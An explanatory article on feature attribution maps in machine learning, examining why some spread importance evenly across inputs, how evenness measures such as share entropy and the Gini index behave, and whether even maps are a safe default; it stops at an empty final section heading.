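# Attribution maps that spread importance evenly over the input

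## What an attribution map is, and what makes one even

An attribution map gives each part of a machine-learning model's input a score meant to show how much that part contributed to one output. The parts are pixels for an image classifier, words or pieces of words for a language model, and table columns for a credit-scoring model. People usually draw an image's scores as a heatmap, which much of the literature calls a saliency map. Developers use attribution maps to check what a model relies on. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which its accuracy alone would not have revealed.

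Some maps give every part of the input about the same score. Such a map may be correct, since some models use all parts of their input equally. It may also come from a method whose result hardly depends on the model.

### Scores, reference inputs and completeness

Here, a model is a function f that takes n numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns one number, such as the score for the class "dog". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as n scores (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to f(x) relative to a second input x′, called the baseline or reference input. The paper uses a baseline because people blame a cause for an outcome by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. A network has no setting for "absent", so an actual input has to represent absence. A common choice is an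 all-black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text.

The choice of reference input can determine whether a map is even. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the reference input (0, 0), integrated gradients, a method described below, gives the even map (½, ½). Against (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), with all the importance on the second feature, because only that feature now differs from its reference value.

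Many methods aim at completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This is one equation in n unknowns. As Wang and colleagues point out, infinitely many maps satisfy it, so a method needs further assumptions to arrive at a single one.

Converting scores into shares helps compare maps whose scores differ in overall size. A feature's share is its absolute score divided by the sum of all absolute scores in the map. Shares discard the sign, so the scores (1, −1, 1, −1) have four equal shares of 25%, although two features raised the output and two lowered it. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) treats the sign as the difference between an attribution map, which contains evidence for and against, and a saliency map, whose values are never negative.

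### The main families of method

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes an early approach to deep networks that uses gradients. It starts with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. A single backward pass computes all of them. The method uses no reference input, and the scores need not add up to f(x) − f(x′).

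Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies it by the distance that each feature travels:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The rate at which f changes along the line is, by the chain rule, the sum over all features of each partial derivative times the total change in that feature, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The scores therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′) by the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the method is complete. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral.

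Removal methods take out part of the input and measure how the output changes. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, that probability fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

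Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. In an attribution map, the features are switched from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, and the Shapley value of feature i is the average change in the output when feature i is switched, taken over all possible orders. An exact calculation for n features has to consider 2ⁿ combinations, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so software estimates the values from samples.

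Local linear approximation fits a simple model to the complicated one. The best-known version, LIME, creates many variants of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The function's coefficients are the scores. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that seven other methods are also local linear fits, including plain gradients, integrated gradients, removal of single features and a regression-based form of Shapley values. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they sample and in how they measure the misfit.

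Layer-wise relevance propagation assigns all of f(x) to the output neuron as its score, then works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it. Under the simplest rule, each of those neurons receives a share proportional to its contribution to the activation. The total stays the same at every layer, so the input scores add up to f(x).

Unlike the scores above, attention weights are computed by the model itself. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each attention layer takes a weighted average of information from different words, and the network recomputes the weights for every input. *Attentional Policies for Cross-Context Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes them as measures of the relations between elements. Some practitioners read them as importance scores, although the weights in each average add up to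 1 whatever the output is, and they describe one step inside the network, which may have little effect on the final result.

### Even, blank and speckled maps

An even map has scores that are all equal or nearly equal, and how close they must be depends on the numerical measure of evenness. If the scores are exactly equal and the map is complete, each score must be (f(x) − f(x′))/n. Anyone can calculate this value from two runs of the model, without an attribution method. Equal division is the rule that always assigns this score, whatever the individual features do. For example, if the output rises from 0 to 0.9 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, every pixel receives about 0.000018.

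A blank map is one in which every score is zero. On a heatmap it can look just like an even map, a single flat colour, although an even map with non-zero scores credits every feature. A blank map's shares are undefined because calculating them would mean dividing by zero. Completeness excludes a blank map unless f(x) = f(x′), but a method without completeness can return one even after a large change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Between the reference input 0 and the input 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but it stops rising at x = 1, so the gradient at 2 is zero and the map is blank. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that decision trees also have zero gradients, and so blank maps, almost everywhere, because a tree's output is constant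 within each region of the input space.

In a speckled map, neighbouring scores differ sharply, but no region scores higher overall than the others. In the scores (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0), for example, any two neighbours average 0.75, so blurring makes the map even. Gradients of image classifiers often look like this. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the usual explanation that training rewards correct classification but not smooth gradients. In the experiments of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), gradient maps were the least useful of the methods compared for a network that seemed to rely on the background of its images, because they broke up a large important area into small scattered patches. They were the most useful method for a network that identified leaves by their fine veins or margins. Speckle may therefore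 come from a broad area that matters to the model, and someone who dismisses it as noise could miss a real dependence on the background.

### Inductive bias in models and in explanation methods

Infinitely many maps satisfy completeness, so something other than the evidence has to select one. Machine learning researchers call this a bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from agreement with the examples. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) formally defines the inductive bias of a learning algorithm as a minimal set of assumptions from which, together with the training data and a new input, the algorithm's prediction follows by deduction. The term is not pejorative here. Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, stress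 that no algorithm can generalise without some such preference.

In its first sense, the term concerns the model, especially its architecture. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) compares the standard building blocks. A fully connected layer has a very weak bias because every input unit can affect every output unit through a separate weight. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position of an image. This builds in two assumptions before training begins: that nearby pixels belong together (locality) and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears (translation invariance).

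The second sense concerns the explanation method. Different attributions can fit the same model behaviour, and which one a method produces depends on its assumptions. These may lie in the reference input, the neighbourhood it samples or the rule it uses to divide the total. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. Axioms are assumptions too. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a short set of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and offers four sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class of methods.

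Han and colleagues prove that, however well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the smallest worst-case error any linear function could achieve over the whole input space. If the model is itself linear, that smallest error is zero, so the theorem places no limit on how well the explanation can fit.

The two kinds of bias are hard to separate in practice. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained language classifiers on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels, so there was nothing to learn, and then checked which token each method ranked highest. On ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the string. The top-ranked tokens from integrated gradients were spread more evenly over positions but were more often full stops than commas. Both methods were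 applied to the same kind of network, so the difference must come from the methods, although the patterns also depended on the type of network and the random seed.

### Two models with the same output

Two very small models, each with four input features, illustrate the problem of even maps. The input is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the reference input is (0, 0, 0, 0).

Model A: f(x) = 3·x₁

Model B: f(x) = 0.75·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

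Both models output 3 for the input and 0 for the reference input. Both are linear, and gradients, integrated gradients, removal of one feature at a time, Shapley values, a local linear fit and relevance propagation all give (3, 0, 0, 0) for Model A and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) for Model B. Attention weights do not apply, as neither model has an attention layer. Large networks usually have no such agreed answer to check a map against.

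The even map (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) is exactly right for Model B but wrong about every feature in Model A. There, x₁ receives a quarter of what it contributed, and x₂, x₃ and x₄ each receive 0.75 although they are inert features, meaning they never affect the output. Checking completeness does not reveal the error, because the scores add up to 3 in both cases. Someone who trusted the map would expect Model A's output to fall from 3 to 2.25 if x₁ dropped to 0, but it would fall to 0.

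Suppose a reader sees the output and these four equal scores, but not the model. Günther and colleagues describe exactly what this reader knows. The reader starts with all the models they consider possible, rules out those that don't give the observed output, and then rules out those that would not have received the observed map. The reader learns from the map only what they rule out in the second step. If they rule out nothing in that step, the explanation is trivial.

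The result depends on facts the map does not contain. If the reader knows the method was integrated gradients and the model is a weighted sum of the four features with no constant term, the scores are the weights and only Model B remains. If the method was equal division and all the candidates output 0 for the reference input, the second step eliminates nothing, because Model A, Model B and every other candidate with an output of 3 receive the same map. Prior knowledge can have the same effect. Günther and colleagues observe that a gradient of (1, 1, …, 1) is uninformative to someone who already knew that the model was linear with that gradient.

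*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for sufficiently rich classes of model, attribution methods that are complete and preserve weighted sums of models, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, can fail to beat random guessing about a model's behaviour. Neural networks are easily rich enough for the proof to apply. A reader may therefore be able to conclude little from four equal scores alone.

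## Measuring how evenly a map is spread

An image's attribution map has tens of thousands of scores, too many to compare by eye, so calling it "nearly even" requires a numerical measure. Researchers have proposed several, usually called measures of complexity or sparsity. Most were meant to predict whether a person could understand an explanation, so by these measures a concentrated map counts as better than an even one.

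### Share entropy

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, start from the shares p₁, …, pₙ. Shares are never negative and add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and the measure is its Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

A share of zero adds nothing to the sum. H is 0 when one feature has the whole total, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n shares are equal. H is ln 4, or 1.386, for the even map (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) and 0 for the one-feature map (3, 0, 0, 0). Raising e to the power H gives the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy, which is 4 for the even map and 1 for the one-feature map.

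Bhatt and colleagues want H to be low because people cannot process much information at once. They call a map with equal scores complex "even if it is faithful", and they measure faithfulness separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses share entropy, because even a short list of top-ranked features is hard to use if their scores are similar. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) notes that the measure is convenient to compute but may not match what people find complex.

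Dividing H by ln n gives a normalised version that runs from 0 to 1. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 50,176 and the maximum of H is 10.82. Suppose now that every score is pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the sign removed. If s is a score and m the mean score, the definition can be rewritten as

H = ln n − average of (s/m) ln(s/m)

For this kind of noise the average is about 0.284, so H is 10.54, or 97% of the maximum. The map is speckled, with many scores near zero and others at twice the mean or more, yet the percentage makes it look almost perfectly even, mostly because H is logarithmic. The equivalent number of equally important pixels is about 37,800, only three quarters of the total.

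### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute scores of an attribution map. With the shares sorted from smallest to largest, the formula in Hurley and Rickard (2008), *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, becomes

G = 1 − (2/n) × [p₁(n − ½) + p₂(n − 1½) + … + pₙ(½)]

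Unlike entropy, the Gini index is lower for more even maps. An even map has an index of 0, and a map with a single non-zero score has an index of 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four features and 0.99998 for the image. The noise map has an index of √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The same noise is therefore 97% of the way to perfect evenness by normalised share entropy, but about two fifths of the way from perfect evenness to a single pixel by the Gini index. Both figures are correct, but readers would get very different impressions of the map if a paper reported only one of them.

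Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the study of wealth. For example, moving some of a large score to a smaller one should lower the sparsity, and multiplying every score by the same number should not change it. Only the Gini index met all six.

Chalasani and colleagues used the index to check whether adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered slightly to mislead it, makes maps sparser. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average index for integrated gradients was 0.081 higher with adversarial training than with ordinary training. They reported differences because the absolute level can be misleading. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, most pixels are black. With a black reference input, integrated gradients gives these pixels a score of zero whatever the network has learned, because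 they equal their reference value, so the index is already high for an ordinarily trained network.

### Two entropies that disagree

A second entropy appears in the literature, and it is easy to confuse with the first. Histogram entropy sorts the scores into bins by value and takes the entropy of the fractions π₁, …, π_B that fall into each of the B bins:

−(π₁ ln π₁ + π₂ ln π₂ + … + π_B ln π_B)

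The entropy of the histogram of scores is 0 when all scores fall in one bin and ln B when each of the B bins holds the same number of scores. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) gives this formula as part of a version of the parameter randomisation test, which replaces a model's learned weights with random ones.

Share entropy depends on how the total is divided among the features, while histogram entropy depends on how varied the values are. A perfectly even map therefore has the highest possible share entropy and a histogram entropy of zero. The table compares five maps, each with scores that add up to 3. The histograms use four bins of equal width between each map's lowest and highest score.

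| Map | Scores | Share entropy | Normalised share entropy | Gini index | Histogram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.386 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly even | 0.765, 0.755, 0.745, 0.735 | 1.386 | 1.00 | 0.008 | 1.386 |
| Graded | 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.280 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Speckled | 1.5, 0, 1.5, 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| One-feature | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.562 |

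The second row shows that histogram entropy is unstable when scores are nearly even. Differences of about one per cent between neighbouring scores move it from its minimum to its maximum, because the bins shrink to fit the range of the scores. If a single bin held all four scores, the entropy would be zero again. An image-sized map with one non-zero pixel out of 50,176 also has a histogram entropy near zero, about 0.0002, because all its other scores are zero. A low value therefore cannot distinguish a map that credits every pixel equally from one that credits a single pixel.

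### What distorts the numbers

Because shares discard the sign, the map (1, −1, 1, −1) is perfectly even by both share entropy and the Gini index. Averaging maps can also raise entropy. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of two maps of two features, (−1, 0) and (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has an entropy of ln 2, the highest possible for two features.

Adding a positive constant to every score makes a non-negative map measure as more even. Adding 1 to (3, 0, 0, 0) gives (4, 1, 1, 1), which lowers the Gini index from 0.75 to 0.32 and raises normalised share entropy from 0 to 0.83. Adding 10 instead gives a Gini index of 0.05 and an entropy of 0.99. A heatmap whose colours run from the lowest score to the highest would look the same in all three cases. Hurley and Rickard consider this sensitivity desirable because giving everyone the same large sum makes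 relative wealth more equal. For attribution maps, it makes the result depend on preprocessing. Software that rescales a map by subtracting its lowest score turns (13, 10, 10, 10) back into a one-feature map. If some scores are negative, adding a constant can also make the map measure as less even. For example, adding 1 to (2, −1, −1, −1) leaves only one non-zero score.

The meaning of a raw entropy value also depends on the number of features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations across 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. The maximum share entropy is 1.386 for the smallest dataset and 7.48 for the largest, so a raw value of 1.386 would mean perfect evenness in the smallest and strong concentration in the largest.

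Normalising helps only in part. If a map gives equal scores to one quarter of the features and zero to the rest, its normalised share entropy is 0 with four features but 0.87 with 50,176 pixels, although the same fraction of the input is highlighted. The Gini index is 0.75 in both cases, since copying every score the same number of times does not change it. Padding does change it. Four equal scores have a Gini index of 0, and adding four zeros raises it to 0.5. A black border around a photograph could therefore make an explanation look sparser.

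The last distortion comes from the choice of what counts as a feature. It affects the comparison in *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13 attribution methods on models that read scanned documents. Some of these models combine words, their positions on the page and the page image. Gradient methods give a separate score to every number in a word's internal representation and to every pixel value. Removal methods score whole segments, so their maps are coarser and get lower complexity scores regardless of the quality of the explanations.

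To compare the methods fairly, Saifullah and colleagues first add up the scores within each word and each image patch. They then scale down the larger groups, so that a word of three tokens does not gain importance just because it has three scores. On average across their complexity measures, LIME, raw attention weights, occlusion and removing single groups ranked best. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from samples, ranked far below the rest.

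Grouping makes the comparison fairer, but it can also change how even a map measures. Summing neighbouring pairs in the speckled map (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0) evens it out, as blurring does, and lowers its Gini index from 0.5 to 0. The same pairing turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into a blank map. A claim that a map is even is therefore incomplete without the size of the units.

### Taking account of where the scores lie

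The speckled map (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0) and the block (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) have the same value on every measure in the table because none of the formulas uses position. Shuffling the pixels of a heatmap that outlines a dog would leave its entropy and Gini index unchanged.

*Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (Mesgari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for images that does use position. It keeps the fifth of the pixels with the highest absolute scores, about 10,000 in a 224 by 224 image, and links them with a minimum spanning tree, the set of straight lines with the smallest total length that connects them all. Cohesion is the number of retained pixels divided by the length of the tree, which is high when the pixels touch. Spread is 1 divided by the square root of the area of the smallest convex shape that encloses the pixels, so a higher value means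 that they occupy less of the image. The compactness score is the product of cohesion and spread, multiplied by a constant to make the numbers easier to read.

On 250 photographs and a ResNet classifier, integrated gradients had an average score of 116 and Grad-CAM 265. Grad-CAM calculates importance on a coarse grid inside the network, typically 7 by 7, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. Much of its high score therefore comes from the enlargement, which would produce smooth patches whatever the network had learned. Mesgari and colleagues state that compactness measures legibility and is unrelated to whether an attribution is correct.

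The measure also works poorly for maps that are exactly even, because all their scores tie and there is no top fifth to select. If the software keeps every pixel, a perfectly even map scores as about a fifth more compact than the average map from integrated gradients, because adjoining pixels can be joined by very short connections. The compactness score helps distinguish a patch from scattered dots, but it does not replace a measure of evenness.

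### Correct maps with poor scores

Developers of attribution methods often present concentrated maps as better. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), for instance, describes its maps as sparser and more faithful than those from existing methods. Its method selects five groups of interacting pixels and caps the size of each, so some of that sparsity follows from the design. Other researchers have built entropy directly into a method, as in entropy-regularised integrated gradients.

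Klotz and colleagues object that this preference comes from ordinary photographs, where a class such as "dog" depends on a few distinctive parts and the rest is background. In a satellite or aerial image, a forest or field may fill the whole frame with the same texture, and a classifier could use evidence from all of it. In one of their examples, an image labelled "forest", nearly every pixel is forest. Occlusion, which covers one square at a time, produces a map that highlights the forest uniformly and has a Gini index of 0.08. Layer-wise relevance propagation produces a map that highlights a small area and has an index of 0.47. Klotz and colleagues regard the first map as accurate and easy to read and the second as misleading, but the second scores better on the index.

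They also tested how reliable ten evaluation measures were on three collections of such images. A reliable measure should give similar results after a small disturbance to the model or image, and clearly different results after a large one. On a scale where 1 is ideal, share entropy averaged 0.63 and the Gini index averaged 0.57. The best measure, which tracks how much a map changes when the input changes slightly, averaged 0.79.

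The forest example is more persuasive about the index than about the map. Forest covers the image, but the classifier might still rely on one corner of it. Klotz and colleagues note that a small region can contain all the information needed to recognise a class that covers a large area. Their occlusion square was also 50 pixels wide and moved 10 pixels at a time, so each pixel away from the edges received an average over 25 overlapping positions. This would smooth the map even if the classifier used only a small patch. Deciding which of the two maps is right would require examining the classifier.

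Share entropy, the Gini index, histogram entropy and the compactness score can show that a map is even, but not whether its evenness is a fault, because their only input is the map. They give the map (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) the same values whether it describes Model B correctly or Model A wrongly.

### Effective complexity

One measure in this family, effective complexity, does require running the model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) define it in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*. Their procedure ranks the features by absolute score, fixes the first k at their actual values, lets the others vary, and calculates the expected error relative to the original output. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which this error is below a chosen tolerance. It ranges from 1 to n, the number of features.

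They tried it on a formula with six inputs, two of them inert:

f(x) = ⅔ e^(x₀ + x₁) − x₃ sin(x₂) + x₂

At the chosen input, x₃ was 0.99. Fixing x₃ at that value makes the last two terms nearly cancel, so x₂ hardly matters and three features are enough. Plain gradients ranked those three highest and had an effective complexity of 3. Integrated gradients ranked x₀ below x₂ and required four features, while random scores required all six.

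A second test used a single news excerpt and a network that sorted news by topic. All three methods gave non-zero scores to 25 words, but effective complexity was 17 words for plain gradients and 6 for integrated gradients. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez kept those words and replaced the rest at random, the predicted topic stayed the same in 77% and 76% of cases, respectively. A map with many non-zero scores can therefore still identify a small group of words that is sufficient for the prediction, although one excerpt is weak evidence about the methods in general.

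Suppose that each feature in the two small models is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the error is the squared difference from the original output, and the tolerance is 0.1. Model A, whose correct map is (3, 0, 0, 0), has an effective complexity of 1 because fixing x₁ removes all error. Model B, whose correct map is even, has an effective complexity of 4 because leaving just one feature free produces an expected error of 0.28.

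Effective complexity uses the scores only to rank the features, and the wrong, even map for Model A gives all four the same score. If the software happens to place x₁ first, the result is 1, as for the correct map; if it places x₁ last, the result is 4, as for Model B. Although effective complexity does use the model, its value for a perfectly even map depends on how the software breaks ties.

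## Whether an even map is a safe answer

When nobody knows which features a model uses, an even map can seem like the cautious choice. A map that highlights the wrong region may lead a developer to fix the wrong thing, while an even map highlights nothing. The argument that even maps are safe has three premises:

- An even map singles out no wrong feature.
- An even map is stable, so small changes to the input hardly alter it.
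- Equal division, the rule that always produces even maps, meets most of the axioms that people use to justify attribution methods.

Each premise is largely true, but the conclusion does not follow. Equal division requires only the model's outputs for the input and the reference input, so it has these properties no matter which features the model uses.

### Singling out no wrong feature

Suppose a developer knows that Model A, f(x) = 3·x₁, outputs 3, but can't look inside the model to see which of its four features is responsible. If the developer guesses one feature and assigns it the whole total, the guess will be right one time in four and will otherwise credit an inert feature with the entire output. The even map (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) is the average of the four possible guesses, so its error on any one feature is never that large. A forecaster who knows nothing about the four horses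 in a race does much the same by giving each a 25% chance of winning.

An attribution score measures how much a feature contributed, not the probability that it contributed. If there is a 25% chance that x₂ contributed 3, and nothing otherwise, its expected contribution is 0.75. That is the same as if it certainly contributed 0.75, although the two cases describe very different states of knowledge. An attribution map gives only one number per feature, with no measure of confidence, so a reader can't tell which case a score of 0.75 represents.

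A reader who takes the scores as contributions will credit each of Model A's three inert features with a quarter of the total. A developer who means "unknown" should write "unknown" or give a range. If the developer knows only that the total is 3 and that no feature lowers the output, the range for each contribution is 0 to 3. This range is correct for Model A and also for Model B, where the even map is exactly right.

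The benefit of avoiding false positives, features wrongly marked as important, depends on what the reader will do with the map. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant needs a list without false positives, because acting on a listed feature should change the decision. The scientist can use knowledge of the field to rule out false positives and may worry more about leads the explanation misses.

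An even map helps neither the applicant nor the scientist. If Model A scored loan applications, an applicant who saw four equal scores would expect improving any feature to help equally, but three of the four improvements would achieve nothing. The scientist would miss no leads, but would only have a list of all the features, which was available before anyone ran the method.

### An auditor looking for a watermark

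Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark that appears on many training photographs of one class. The image is 224 by 224 pixels, and the watermark is a 32 by 32 pixel square in one corner, about 2% of the area. The classifier outputs 0.9 for the image and 0 for a black reference image. It either depends on the watermark alone or ignores it completely.

Equal division returns the same map in both cases. The watermark as a whole receives about 0.018. Suppose the auditor initially thought there was a 30% chance that the classifier depended on the watermark. The map was certain to appear under either hypothesis, so by Bayes' rule the new probability is

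(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The auditor has learned nothing, and this would be true whatever the starting probability. The explanation is trivial in Günther and colleagues' sense.

An even map could mislead an auditor because it gives each region a share of the importance equal to its share of the area. A watermark that covers 2% of a photograph gets 2% of the importance, even if the classifier depends on nothing else, and a horse that fills 60% gets 60%. An auditor who approves classifiers when most of the importance falls on the animal would therefore approve one that depends only on the watermark.

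The auditor can test directly whether the classifier depends on the watermark by blacking it out and running the classifier once more. The output falls from 0.9 to 0 if the classifier depends on the watermark alone, and stays at 0.9 if the classifier ignores it.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, asked people a similar question. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption naming the animal in the other. One network learned to rely on the picture. A second learned to rely on the caption, because they often replaced the picture with a random one during its training. Both were more than 95% accurate. Sixteen people then looked at attribution maps and judged which half each network was using, where guessing would be right half the time.

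They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with smoothed gradients and 53% with integrated gradients. Some of the maps highlighted both halves. Accuracy rose to 88% with a map designed to predict the effect of removing either half. Each percentage rests on only 32 judgements, and Yeh and colleagues designed the best-scoring method to answer the question they asked. Still, the other three results show that people may do no better than chance even with a map to look at. An even map would also leave them guessing, because it gives both halves equal importance for both networks.

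The best remaining defence of an even map is that it looks uninformative. A reader who notices this will look for other evidence, but is more likely to trust a wrong map with a clear pattern. This advantage depends on the display. If the colour scale runs from the lowest score to the highest, the nearly even map (0.765, 0.755, 0.745, 0.735) still uses the full range of colours. A list of "top features" would have the same problem.

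### Stability under small changes

People want stable explanations for good reasons. As *What Makes a Good Explanation?* points out, users tend to assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar inputs, and an unstable method allows an attacker to change the explanation by altering the input imperceptibly. Yeh and colleagues measure stability by max-sensitivity. If Φ(x) is the map for input x, its max-sensitivity is

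max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all inputs y within a distance r of x

The double bars stand for the length of the list of differences, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. In practice, the researchers drew 50 random inputs near x and took the largest difference they found.

They point out that a constant explanation, which returns the same scores for every input, has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible value. They do not regard this as a merit, and they use the example to show that stability is only part of what an explanation needs.

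Equal division is not quite constant, because its scores change with the output. If each feature of Model A can move by up to 0.1, the output can move by up to 0.3. Equal division then changes each of the four scores by 0.075, which is a change of Euclidean length 0.15 in the whole map, so its max-sensitivity is 0.15. Integrated gradients has a max-sensitivity of 0.3, because it changes the score of x₁ by 0.3 and leaves the others at zero.

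No complete method can be more stable than equal division. If the output changes by Δ while the reference input stays fixed, completeness requires the changes in the scores to add up to Δ. Of all lists of n numbers that add up to Δ, the one with n equal entries has the smallest Euclidean length, |Δ|/√n. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, √n is 224, so the map moves by less than half a per cent of the change in output. Yeh and colleagues also rescaled every map to a length of 1 before measuring it. The equal-division map then stays exactly constant as long as the total keeps its sign.

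The stability premise is therefore as strong as it could be, but the calculation uses nothing about the model except the size of its output. The gradient of Model A is also perfectly stable. It is (3, 0, 0, 0) at every input because the model uses the same feature in the same way everywhere. Max-sensitivity is zero for both a constant even map and this correct one.

Sometimes the correct map should change between similar inputs. A lending model might look at income for applicants below the retirement age and at savings for those above it. Two applicants a month apart in age should then get different maps if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Yeh and colleagues raise this objection to stability themselves, noting that an explanation may need some sensitivity because the model is sensitive. A stable map would hide the threshold, which an auditor might need to find.

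### Checking a map's predictions

To check whether a map fits the model, Yeh and colleagues define a second measure, infidelity. It compares the change in output that the map predicts with the change that actually occurs. Let I be a random perturbation, meaning the amounts subtracted from each feature. Then

infidelity = average of [I·Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The term I·Φ(x) is the predicted fall in the output, found by multiplying each feature's change by its score and adding up the results. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). A perfect map has an infidelity of 0. In Models A and B, removing a feature changes it from 1 to 0, so the predicted fall is the sum of the removed features' scores.

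Suppose one feature of Model A, chosen at random, is set to 0. With the even map, the predicted fall is always 0.75. If the feature is x₁, the output actually falls by 3, and the squared error is 2.25², or 5.0625. If it is any of the other three, the output does not change and the squared error is 0.5625. The average is

(5.0625 + 3 × 0.5625) / 4 = 1.69

The table shows how the result depends on the number of features removed. Where several choices are possible, each is equally likely.

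| Map of Model A | Scores | One feature removed | Two features removed | All four removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.69 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Blank | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.25 | 4.50 | 9.00 |
| One wrong feature | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 4.50 | 6.00 | 0 |

The single-removal column partly supports the case for caution. The even map does better than a map that gives all the credit to one wrong feature, and 0.75 is the best value to assign if all four features get the same one. Guessing the responsible feature at random would give an average infidelity of 3.38, because the guess would be exactly right a quarter of the time and have an infidelity of 4.50 otherwise. The even map's infidelity is half that average. Someone who doesn't know which feature is responsible, and is judged by squared error, should choose the even map.

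The even map's advantage over a blank map nearly disappears in large inputs, however. When one feature out of n determines the whole output, the even map's infidelity is lower than the blank map's by a fraction of 1/n. The reduction is a quarter in Model A but only 0.002% in an image of 50,176 pixels. For a classifier that depends on one pixel of such an image, an even map would therefore predict the effect of removing single pixels about as badly as a blank map.

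In the last column, the perturbation removes the whole input. The predicted fall is then the sum of all the scores, so every complete map has a perfect infidelity of 0, even the one that gives everything to x₂. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that, with a fixed perturbation from the input to the reference input, an explanation has the lowest possible infidelity exactly when it is complete.

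Other perturbations favour other methods. Removing one feature at a time favours scores computed the same way, very small changes to single features favour gradients, and a particular weighting of subsets favours Shapley values. A low infidelity therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the perturbation. For an even map, a score of 0 may show only that the equal shares add up to the correct total.

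### How far smoothing helps

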